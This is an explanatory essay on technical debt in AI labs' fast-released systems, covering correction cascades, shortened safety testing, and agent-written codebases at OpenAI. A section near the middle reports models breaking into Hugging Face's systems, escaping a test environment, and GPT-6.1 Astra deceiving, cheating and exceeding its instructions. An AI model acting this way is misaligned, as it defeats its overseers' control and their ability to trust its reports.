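# Technical debt in rapidly released AI systems and its effect on later safety work

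## What is technical debt, and how does it arise in AI systems?

Technical debt is the extra future work that a software team creates when it chooses a quicker solution over one that is easier to maintain. The term comes from ordinary programming, where engineers use it for anything from a copied block of code to a badly planned database. Companies that build large AI models also create technical debt when they release products under time pressure, since some of these products contain code, written instructions or training choices that the engineers mean to replace later. Until they do, other parts of the system can come to rely on these stopgaps. A lab that wants to change its model's behaviour, or check that the model is safe, then has to deal with everything that relies on them.

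### The debt metaphor

The programmer Ward Cunningham came up with the technical debt metaphor while building WyCash+, a program for managing short-term investments. *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992) compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team promptly pays it back with a rewrite. Until then, every minute programmers spend on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can bring an engineering organisation to a standstill.

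*Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) defines the principal of a technical debt as what it would now cost to develop a different or better solution. The interest is the additional cost to the project while the debt remains, through slower work, new defects and lost quality. Suppose a team copies its login code into four products because building one shared version would take six extra days. Those six days are the principal. Every later change to the login needs four edits and four rounds of testing, which take an extra day each time, and that day is interest. After six changes, the team has spent as many days on interest as the repair would have taken, and it still has to build the shared version to clear the debt. The principal can also grow, because the longer a shortcut stays, the more code engineers build around it and the more they must revise to remove it.

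Interest stops when the team repays the debt or when nobody needs to change the code. Wiese (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*, gives the example of an old system that a company is about to replace. However ugly the code, its debt is no longer a problem because nobody will have to change it.

Teams can take on technical debt without knowing it. Fowler (2009), in *Technical Debt Quadrant*, distinguished deliberate debt from inadvertent debt, and prudent debt from reckless debt. A team that ships a rough design to make a release date, after considering how much work it will take to fix, takes on deliberate and prudent debt. A team that has never learned good design takes on inadvertent and reckless debt. Fowler thought prudent and inadvertent debt was inevitable even for excellent designers, because it can take a year of work on a program to learn how they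 should have designed it.

Programmers disagree somewhat about what counts as technical debt. Robert Martin argued that a mess is not a debt and that the term should cover only considered decisions. Fowler replied that debt is a metaphor, so what matters is whether it helps people think about a design problem and explain it to managers. Cunningham's view is closer to Martin's. In his 2009 video *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he rejects the idea that the metaphor excuses writing poor code now with the intention of doing a good job later. He meant code that honestly reflects a partial understanding and is clean enough to rework once the team understands more. Much of the temporary code in rapidly released AI systems would not meet that standard.

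Outside changes can also create debt that the team did not choose. In *Technical Debt Management*, Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2024) mention a third-party library whose provider stops supporting it. Code that uses the library then takes more work to maintain, even though the code itself has not changed.

Taking on technical debt can still be reasonable. An early release can meet a contractual deadline, bring in user comments while the design is still easy to change, or show that an approach won't work before anyone has spent a year on it. A team with little money and a fixed date may have no other way to release. Where the interest is small, as in rarely changed code, carrying the debt indefinitely can take less work than repairing the code. But taking on debt is sound only when somebody has a fair idea of what the interest will be.

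### Where debt can sit in a lab's system

A trained model is only one part of the product a user sees. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015), a paper by Google engineers, estimated that at most 5% of the code in a mature machine-learning system might do machine learning. Technical debt can build up in the rest of the code, and also in parts of the system that are not code.

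The training pipeline consists of the data, reward signals and code that produce a model. A reward signal is a score that steers training towards some outputs and away from others. A shortcut here might be a hastily written rule for grading answers. The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the trained model and return its answers to users. Its condition affects the quality of those answers. For example, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced degraded answers from the company's Claude models in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs.

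An AI system includes prompts and filters as well as the model. A system prompt is a standing set of instructions that the developer gives the model along with the user's input, and a filter is a separate check that blocks or flags a request or an answer. Prompts are easy to edit and look self-explanatory, so they are a natural place for quick fixes. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts that have no owner, tests or documentation, and for phrases, such as a stray "IMPORTANT!!!", whose purpose nobody remembers. In May 2025, one unreviewed change to the system prompt of Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot, pushed politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and requiring review of changes to them.

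Evaluation tools are the test questions, grading programs and past results a lab uses to judge whether a new version is better or safer. Debt in these tools is awkward because engineers use them to detect problems elsewhere. Dingler describes evaluation baselines that only a former employee remembers, so nobody can tell whether a score has fallen. Finally, debt arises in ordinary product code, which includes the app, user accounts, payments and, increasingly, the code behind AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with outside software. *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) lists a planning loop, an interface for calling tools, memory, safety layers and a route for handing cases to a human. Engineers can add a local patch at each connection between these parts.

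The Claude and Grok incidents happened at labs, but the catalogues by Dingler and by Hydari and colleagues cover businesses in general that use language models. From these catalogues, it is fairly safe to infer that labs have the same kinds of debt in their own products.

### How machine learning adds to the debt

Sculley and colleagues argued that machine-learning systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code plus some of their own. Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) had presented a shorter version, *Machine Learning*, at a workshop the year before. The additional problems arise mainly because engineers cannot easily isolate one part of such a system from the others. A programmer can specify exactly what a sorting routine must do and then replace it with any other routine that does the same, but people use machine learning precisely when they cannot specify the desired behaviour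 in this way.

The Google engineers summed up the result as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model predicts from a hundred inputs and the typical values of one input shift, retraining may change the weights on the other ninety-nine. Changing the training settings, sampling methods or choice of data may have the same effect.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) later found something similar in language models, testing the same prompts across successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Most behaviour stayed stable or improved, but in 22.9% of cases it got worse. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that prompts left unstated, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce skimmable answers. The prompts did not specify that answers should be skimmable, so a developer who depended on this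 had no warning.

Going back to the old version is not a simple fix, because it can introduce new errors. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while reverting to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's. These studies cover people who build on someone else's model, but a lab's own products depend on its models in the same way.

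Such effects are harder to foresee when a system has undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use its output without its owners' knowledge. For example, one team might log the scores from its content filter, and another team might start using those logs to choose training data. The filter's owners could then unknowingly alter a future model by adjusting a threshold. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers under deadline pressure will use the most convenient signal unless access restrictions stop them.

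Glue code is the supporting code that gets data into and out of a general-purpose package. It tends to make a system dependent on the quirks of that package. If engineers write all their safety tests around the output format of one serving package, they must rewrite the tests before they can try another. The equivalent in agent systems is a chain of handoffs. Hydari and colleagues describe an insurance workflow in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. The workflow worked, but a change to one step could require the company to recheck the entire chain.

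Dead experimental code paths arise when engineers test an idea by adding a branch to the live program, then abandon the experiment without deleting the branch. This happens often, because it takes little work to add a branch and a switch that controls which code runs. Ten such switches allow 1,024 combinations, far more than most teams will test. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind.

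Configuration debt builds up in a system's settings. A configuration is a particular combination of settings, versions and hardware under which a system runs, and in a mature system the lines of configuration can far outnumber the lines of ordinary code. In the Google engineers' examples, one input has wrong values for four days in September, another does not exist in the live system and needs a substitute, and a third takes so long to compute that a fourth cannot be used with it. Each of these facts is harmless if someone remembers it. Researchers still use the category, and *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) links configuration debt to security vulnerabilities.

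### How an improvement can make the whole system worse

The remaining mechanism, the correction cascade, begins when a team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one. Training a small additional model to correct the existing model's output is quicker than training a new model for the second problem.

Imagine a general model that scores how risky a user's request is, from 0 to 100. On medical questions its scores are too low, by 10 points when the question concerns an adult and by 6 when it concerns a child. The trouble then develops in stages:

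1. A team building a medical product adds a correction of 10 points to every medical question. Scores for adults are now right, and scores for children are 4 points too high.
2. Another team, building a product for parents, takes the corrected score and subtracts 4. Its scores are now right too.
3. The owners of the general model find the original fault and remove it. Measured alone, their model is better than ever.
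4. The medical product still adds its 10 points, so its scores for adults are 10 too high. The parents' product adds 10 and subtracts 4, so its scores are 6 too high.

Improving the general model makes both products worse for their users. Retraining the medical correction alone leaves the parents' product 4 points too low, so the teams have to update both corrections together or in the right order. Fixing only the medical team's overshoot on children would not have helped either, because the parents' product would have kept subtracting 4 from a score that no longer needed it. Sculley and colleagues called this an "improvement deadlock", in which every component has a known flaw and repairing any one alone damages the system. The owners of the general model may reasonably decide to leave its fault in place. If they do repair it and the parents' team is an undeclared consumer, they will not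 know why the repair caused complaints.

Thorough retraining would fix everything in this invented example, but it may not in a real system. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on a vision system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model estimated distances by comparing images from two cameras, and other models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the distance model with a better one, which cut the average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. Car detection still got worse with both detector designs. Average precision, where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one and from 33.64 to 32.78 for the other.

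The likely reason is that the new distance model had become more accurate on average and on nearby points but less accurate on distant ones, and most cars in the data were far away. Pedestrian detection also got worse in most of the comparisons, for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new distances were more accurate, but the detector was also trained on distant pedestrians, where the data had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new distance model improved detection. Finding this fix required diagnosing the downstream model specifically.

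The drops in car detection are about one point, and they come from a single vision system with a chain of models, which is slightly different from a stack of corrections. The experiment shows that the effect can happen and can survive retraining, but not how often it happens. The closest equivalent for language models is what Hydari and colleagues call a prompt cascade, in which a team adds "be polite", then "do not promise refunds", then an instruction about output format, until nobody can edit the system prompt safely. They offer this as an analogy with the Google paper and give no experimental evidence for it.

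Similar caution applies to the Google paper. Sculley and colleagues wrote it in 2015, years before ChatGPT, and many of their examples concern advertising and spam. It is an experience report by engineers at one company, with no figures for how many systems had undeclared consumers or how much extra work a typical cascade caused. The engineers also concede that technical debt has no strict metric that a team can track over time. According to Avgeriou and Ozkaya's 2024 paper, Google later tested 117 possible indicators and found that no single one predicted the debt its engineers reported in surveys. The list of mechanisms is therefore a good guide to what to look for inside a lab, but it gives little basis for estimating how much debt the lab has.

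### Debt, bugs and unsolved problems

Avgeriou and colleagues propose that a piece of design or code is technical debt if it makes the system harder to change. People often use the term more loosely, for anything wrong with a system. A bug is different from technical debt because it makes the system behave wrongly now, even if nobody ever needs to change it.

Suppose a filter meant to block requests for help with making weapons skips very long messages because of a bug in its code. A team short of time might cut long messages into pieces before they reach the filter. This is a workaround, a change that avoids a fault's symptom without removing its root cause. The filter now checks long messages, so the problem looks solved to users and managers. But the workaround creates technical debt, because everyone who later changes the filter has to allow for the cutting. It may also lead to a new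 bug, in which a harmful request gets through because each piece looks harmless.

Suppose that a determined user can disguise a harmful request so well that no known filter would catch it. This is an unsolved research problem. It has no principal, defined as the cost of building a better solution now, because nobody knows how to build one. A lab can reasonably set a date for repaying a debt, but it can only guess when an open problem will be solved. If a lab describes an open problem as debt, it implies that it could fix the problem with a few months of engineering. Labs can also make the opposite mistake and describe their debt as an open problem, which excuses them from work they know how to do.

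Some of the recurring cost of using language models is not technical debt. The models can give different answers to the same question, so a company must keep testing and monitoring them even if its code is clean. Hydari and colleagues call this expense a "stochastic tax". Technical debt increases it by causing more retries and emergency checks, but some of it would remain even if the company repaid all its debt.

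The definition of technical debt is still changing. Avgeriou and colleagues warn that the metaphor stops being useful if people apply it to everything that harms a software project, and they would keep terms such as "social debt" separate. AI researchers have nonetheless coined "AI safety debt" for the work required to close the gaps between a system's current safety approach and the one required to support its safety claims. Some of those gaps are shortcuts that engineers know how to replace, but others are open research problems, and nobody can yet estimate how much effort those will take.

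## Why do AI labs ship temporary code?

AI labs ship temporary code mainly because an early release brings immediate benefits, mostly to the team that ships it, while the resulting problems appear later and partly affect other people. Competition between labs strengthens this incentive. AI coding tools have begun to change it by making both a shortcut and its replacement quicker to produce.

### Early gains and later costs

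Suppose a team preparing a launch needs code that retries failed requests. Extending the company's shared library would take 15 days, while copying the library and altering the copy takes 3, so the copy saves the team 12 days. Afterwards five teams, including the one that made the copy, each lose 4 days a year keeping the two versions consistent. After about seven months, the company has lost more time than it saved. The launch team loses only 4 days a year itself, so it takes three years to lose the 12 days it saved, and by then its members may be working on something else.

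Economists call this kind of cost an externality because it falls on people who had no say in the decision. Some of them are outside the company. Developers who build on a lab's model may find that an update changes answers they relied on, and safety testers may have only a few days to examine a new model.

Competition makes an early release more valuable. *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026) says that commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026), the post also argues that a lab that holds back on its own can lose ground. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with other labs. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026)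 notes that the labs might struggle to agree. Each lab might be happy to take longer if the others did too, but none wants to delay alone.

OpenAI's safety rules also refer to what its rivals do. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it tests for capabilities that could cause severe harm, and what safeguards it then requires. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a version that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Even with these limits, a rushed release by one lab can lead to weaker requirements at another.

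### One engineer's account of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen, a software engineer, joined OpenAI in May 2024 and helped launch Codex, an AI agent that writes and edits code. In July 2025, three weeks after leaving, he published *Reflections on OpenAI*, which describes the pressure to release and the state of the company's code.

OpenAI had set itself the goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February its staff had several internal tools that worked well, coding products from other companies were multiplying, and the team felt pressure to launch. Two groups merged and built Codex in seven weeks, counting from the first line of code. The team had about eight engineers and four researchers, plus a few designers, marketing staff and a product manager. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight on most nights, and on most weekends, because "every week counted". The team also got its reward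 quickly. By French-Owen's count, Codex produced 630,000 public pull requests in the 53 days after its launch. (A pull request is a proposed change to a body of code, which somebody then accepts or rejects.)

OpenAI had no central committee for planning its software. The team doing the work usually made the decisions, which let people act quickly but also led them to build the same thing several times. French-Owen saw about half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues or running agent loops. An agent loop is code that repeatedly gets the next action from a model, carries it out and returns the result. If engineers find a fault that all these loops share, they have to fix it in each library.

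Nobody enforced style guides across the company. Code that Google veterans had designed for very heavy use sat beside throwaway notebooks by new PhD graduates. The backend monolith, a single large program behind many of the company's services, was "a bit of a dumping ground". The automated checks on the main copy of the code failed more often than an outsider might expect, and even a reduced set of tests could take around 30 minutes. Deploying the monolith took hours, and five people stayed up until 4 a.m. trying to deploy it the night before the Codex launch.

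Slow tests and deployments are a clear case of interest on technical debt, because they delay every later change, including the changes that would clean up the code. If a small repair needs a day of waiting and checking, an engineer with a deadline has a good reason to add another workaround instead.

French-Owen also says that after ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI's engineers organised much of their code around chat messages and conversations. By 2025 this structure was so deeply embedded that he thought it would be risky for other engineers to ignore it. This was a reasonable choice for a chat product, and he doesn't call it a mistake. But Codex was a different sort of product, in which users hand over a task and come back later for the result. The Codex team departed from the chat structure a little, but still used much of the earlier work.

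OpenAI's rapid growth probably made old code harder to maintain. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in French-Owen's first year, and by the end of that year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Many engineers were therefore working with code written before they joined. French-Owen also remarked that research problems people considered boring or already solved would probably get no attention. He was describing research topics, but cleaning up old training or testing code seems likely to be neglected in the same way.

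There is a good argument for writing quick code in these conditions. Three or four prototypes of Codex were circulating inside OpenAI before the company decided to launch one. If each had taken three months to build to a high standard, most of that work would have gone into products that OpenAI never released. Models also change quickly, and French-Owen noted that each new version could greatly alter the load on the company's machines. Careful engineering for the current version may be wasted when the next one arrives. The technical debt begins when the lab releases one of the prototypes and nobody rebuilds it.

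French-Owen's account is one engineer's view of a little over a year at OpenAI. He stressed that its teams differed a lot, and he did not link any of the messy code to a safety failure. He thought such problems existed everywhere and got worse when a company grew very fast, and he credited OpenAI's internal teams with putting a lot of work into improving things. His account cannot show whether Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI had the same problems in 2025. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems", a 2015 paper by Google engineers, described abandoned experiments and improvised connecting code at their own company, so OpenAI is at least not unique. But Google was a much older and larger organisation, and the paper was about different products.

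### Shorter safety tests

Time pressure can affect testing as well as code. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for testing the safety of its models. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023, but had only days for the newer o3. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

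The report made two more specific criticisms. OpenAI had promised to test for dangerous misuse by having experts train a model further on relevant data and then check whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, but it had run these tests only on older, less capable models. Testers also sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are intermediate versions of a model still in development. One former technical employee called this bad practice because the public gets a different version from the one tested. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

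OpenAI also argued that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought the company balanced speed and thoroughness well. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published its updated framework, describing a growing set of automated tests that could keep up with more frequent releases. Experts would still carry out "deep dives" to check that these tests measured the right things.

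The drop in testing time from months to days is therefore hard to interpret by itself. If a program can do in an hour what used to take a person a week, the shorter test skips nothing. But automation doesn't make up for leaving out the extra training, because then nobody runs the test that needs it. A lab that postpones such a test still has to do it later, perhaps after many customers depend on the model. Testing a checkpoint also leaves work for later, though less of it, because somebody should confirm that later changes did not affect the result.

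Outside testers were still short of time in 2026, when some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Several groups might have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on requests, so they could not run large tests in the time available. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, traced these difficulties to the fact that labs don't have to give outsiders access, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the labs.

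Replacing an outdated test can also be expensive. Many models now score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the results no longer distinguish between them. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a harder version of one popular test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that information about one such flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. In technical debt terms, this expense is part of the principal, the cost of replacing the old test, and it gives a lab a reason to keep using that test.

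### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is evidence that AI labs do not always put release dates first. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models for safety, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August, after an unreleased model had escaped from its test environment, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The company's plans, set out in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, included more secure research environments and closer monitoring of models' reasoning. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

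On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the news that day, reporting that the model was due in October and would have appeared in both ChatGPT and Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It showed what the company considered high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The fault was closely connected to an improvement. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reported that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

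OpenAI had been releasing models very quickly before it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, pointed out that GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier in September and two more GPT-6 models only the week before. The cancellation shows that a failed safety test could stop a planned release even at this pace. But by then OpenAI had other strong incentives besides the commercial one. Former researchers' warnings had spread widely, some employees had resigned, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A lab may hold back a bad model partly to protect its reputation.

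The case also has little bearing on temporary code. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because it behaved badly in tests for this behaviour. Half a dozen versions of the same library, or a filter that only one engineer understands, would not lower a model's score in such a test. A lab can therefore be strict about how its models behave and still release them on code it means to replace.

### A product that AI agents wrote

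AI coding agents strengthen the case for temporary code because they can write a first version, or its replacement, much faster than a person can. The most detailed account from a lab is *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), in which an OpenAI engineer describes building an internal product with no code written by hand. Codex wrote the application and its tests, documentation, internal tools and release settings.

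The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers directed the agents at first, and seven did by the end. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product, and some outside testers had access to it. The team estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

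An engineer described a task in a prompt, and Codex worked on it, sometimes for more than six hours. Codex then reviewed its own changes, asked other agents for reviews, and revised the code until all the agent reviewers approved it. Human review of pull requests was optional, and agents often merged their own work. The repository had few merge gates, which are checks that a change must pass before it joins the main code. When a test failed intermittently, the team often reran it later and let the change go ahead.

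Lopopolo conceded that this would be irresponsible in a team that produced changes slowly. The argument for it was that agents could correct mistakes with little effort, while waiting for a person held up the work. That makes sense for faults that show up quickly and that an agent can repair, such as a broken button, but the argument is weaker for faults that stay hidden or do damage before anybody notices.

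The agents created debt by copying patterns already in the repository, including poor ones, so one bad solution could spread through the code. At first the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their working week, removing what they called "AI slop" by hand. If the estimate of a tenfold gain is about right, that time was small compared with the time the agents saved. But the team found that manual cleanup could not keep pace as the agents produced more code.

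It then automated the work in several steps:

1. The engineers wrote their preferences into the repository as fixed rules. One rule told agents to use shared tools instead of writing their own small versions. Another prohibited guessing at the format of incoming data.
2. Codex wrote checking programs to enforce the structure of the code. Within each area of the product, code could depend on other parts only in a set order, and the programs rejected anything else.
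3. Background agents regularly looked for code that broke the rules, updated a quality grade for each part of the product, and opened pull requests with repairs. An engineer could review most of these in less than a minute.
4. Another agent looked for documentation that no longer matched the code and proposed corrections.

The team had a similar problem with its instructions to the agents, which began as one large file that soon filled up with old rules. The agents could not tell which rules still applied, and the engineers stopped maintaining the file. The team replaced it with a guide of about 100 lines that pointed to separate documents, including a list of known technical debt. The problem resembles the prompt debt that Dingler described in businesses, but it arose at a lab, and the team reported fixing it.

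Lopopolo admitted that the team did not know how coherent the design of a system written entirely by agents would remain over years, and warned against assuming that the method would work elsewhere without similar investment in tools. The post gives no count of defects and no comparison with a team that worked conventionally, and OpenAI sells the agent it describes. The post is good evidence that a lab has worked this way and that debt built up quickly enough to take a fifth of the engineers' time, but much weaker evidence that the automated cleanup solved the problem.

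### Speed and quality in open-source projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides more systematic evidence from projects using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers compared 806 open-source projects that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. They followed both groups until August 2025.

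The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project has 100 warnings about its code before it adopts Cursor and 150 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 120. The similar projects suggest that 20 of the new warnings would have appeared anyway, so the method attributes the other 30 to Cursor. More formally, the researchers estimated the average effect of adoption as

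$$ATT = \text{average of } \left(Y_{it} - Y_{it}(0)\right)$$

where $Y_{it}$ is the actual result for project $i$ in month $t$ after adoption, and $Y_{it}(0)$ is the result it would have had without Cursor. Nobody can observe the second number. The researchers predicted it from projects that had not adopted Cursor, or had not adopted it yet. The method therefore assumes that both groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, and the trends before adoption were consistent with this.

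The outcomes included the amount of new code and three signs of technical debt. SonarQube, a program that examines code without running it, counted possible faults, measured repetition, and scored complexity, or how hard the code is for a person to follow.

| Outcome | Average change after adopting Cursor | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +2.6% | No |
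| Lines of code added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings about possible faults | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicate lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

Projects added three to five times as much code as expected in the first month. This gain in speed was gone after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained. Cunningham's debt metaphor describes this pattern.

He and colleagues also tested whether the debt caused the slowdown. In their statistical model, projects whose warnings or complexity increased went on to add less code. But complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the initial gain from Cursor, and it had risen by only 41.6%, so debt probably explains some of the slowdown but not most of it. The researchers thought it very plausible that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated with it on harder work, and stopped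 using it.

Most of the extra debt seems to have come from the amount of code rather than its quality. Once the researchers allowed for each project's size and recent activity, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings. Complexity was still about 9% higher, so the code was somewhat harder to follow than other projects' code. This matters for labs, where agents can write far more code than these projects did. Even if each line is as clean as human code, the total debt will grow unless checking and cleanup grow too.

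The results held up reasonably well when the researchers varied the sample. They were stronger in projects where Cursor users did most of the work, and weaker but still present in very active projects. However, a settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, not how much the team used it. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, whereas a company may require reviews and employ testers. Complexity scores were designed for human-written code and may be too harsh on code that is complicated but easy for a machine to check.

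Another important limit is that most of the projects adopted Cursor before GPT-5 existed, and coding agents have improved greatly since then. Earlier trials gave mixed results on speed. In the review by He and colleagues, small controlled experiments with older coding assistants found productivity gains of 21% to 56% on single tasks, and field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and Cisco found gains of 22% to 36%. But a controlled experiment with early-2025 tools, including Cursor, found that experienced open-source developers did not finish real tasks any faster. Most of these trials timed individual tasks, so they could not detect problems that appeared months later.

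### Whether AI coding adds debt or moves it

In the open-source projects, AI coding raised technical debt. OpenAI's experiment suggests that a team with better agents and strict automatic rules can stop some of this debt from building up. Agents also reduce the principal of a debt, because people spend less time rewriting a bad component. A lab could reasonably ship more temporary code if it expects to replace it with little work. But easier rewriting helps only if somebody notices that the code needs it, and if other systems do not depend on the code's faults.

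Using agents to write code does not give a team people who understand it. OpenAI's million lines came in 1,500 pull requests, or nearly 700 lines each, and each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day. To read everything, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day, even without counting lines that the agents later replaced. Human review was optional, so it is fairly safe to infer that nobody had read most of the code. The team's own standard supports this inference, since the team accepted code that did not match human preferences in style, provided that it was correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs".

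On the other hand, the experiment forced the team to write its decisions down in the repository, because agents could not use knowledge that existed only in a chat thread or in somebody's head. A new engineer might find more explanation there than in an ordinary project, where the reasons for a decision are often lost when the person who made it leaves. But agents wrote these documents too, and a document can be tidy and up to date even if no person has checked its reasoning.

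Relying on agents to understand the code also means relying on their honesty. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into Codex, the tool that wrote and reviewed this team's code. A model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions would be a poor reviewer of another agent's work, and a team that had stopped reading the code would have trouble noticing. OpenAI found this kind of behavior in Astra in testing, before release. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the team's agents misled it.

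AI coding probably increases technical debt when teams accept more code without doing more checking. When they automate the checking well, some of the debt probably moves from the quality of the code to people's understanding of it. Measurements support the first claim, although they come from older tools and mostly small projects. The second claim is an inference from how one team at OpenAI worked. One could test it by timing how long the engineers take to find and repair a fault without help from the agents.

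## How does a temporary workaround become permanent?

A workaround usually becomes permanent without anybody deciding to keep it. Other code comes to depend on it, and its author moves to different work. Removing it gets harder over time but never becomes urgent, because nothing seems to be wrong. Studies of open-source code show that developers remove many of the shortcuts they admit to, often within months, but some stay for years.

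### How a quick fix settles in

In an invented example, a lab's chat product sometimes shows a blank answer because of a fault in its serving stack. An engineer preparing for a launch has no time to look for the fault, so they add a few lines of code that detect a blank answer, resend the request and show the user the second answer. They write "TODO: remove once blank answers are fixed" above the code. Researchers call this self-admitted technical debt, meaning a shortcut that its author acknowledges in a code comment, usually with a word such as TODO or HACK.

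Other code soon depends on the workaround. The billing team starts charging for every request that reaches its system, since the retry has already dealt with the blank ones. An evaluation team writes a grading script that would crash on a blank answer, but nobody notices because none ever arrives. Another team, an undeclared consumer, uses the retry log to estimate how busy the servers are. Each of these choices is sensible, but other parts of the system would now break without the workaround.

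Then people forget why the workaround is there. The engineer changes teams, and the comment doesn't explain what caused the blank answers or how to tell whether somebody has fixed them. Real comments are often no better. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026) manually checked a sample of comments from open-source projects that use large language models. Of the 211 that did admit to a shortcut, 68 contained little more than the word "TODO" or lacked the context to show what was wrong.

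Losing the author of a shortcut matters because authors do much of the cleaning up. *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2017) examined five open-source projects and found that the person who added an admitted shortcut was usually the one who removed it, if it was removed. This does not prove that shortcuts survive because their authors leave, but it is a bad sign for a company growing as fast as OpenAI.

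Once the team forgets why it added the workaround, it starts to take the lack of visible trouble as a sign of safety. A workaround removes a symptom, so the better it works, the less evidence there is of the fault. Engineers call it masking when one piece of code hides the effects of a fault elsewhere. In a real case at Anthropic, a workaround for missing tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) hid a deeper bug. In the invented example, the count of blank answers drops to zero, and a new manager could easily conclude that someone had fixed the fault.

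Automated tests may not reveal the problem either. *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?* (2026) examined 784 shortcuts that developers had flagged in writing as needing attention, across eight open-source Java projects, and found that existing tests covered 60.7% of the affected code. The rest could contain a fault without failing any test.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle. The shuttle's designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rubber seals in its booster rockets. When engineers found such damage after early flights, they analysed it, judged the safety margin sufficient, and kept flying. Each safe return made the damage seem more normal. In January 1986 NASA launched Challenger in much colder weather than on any previous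 shuttle flight. The seals failed, and all seven crew members died. Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, rather than knowingly breaking them, while gradually changing their idea of what counted as acceptable.

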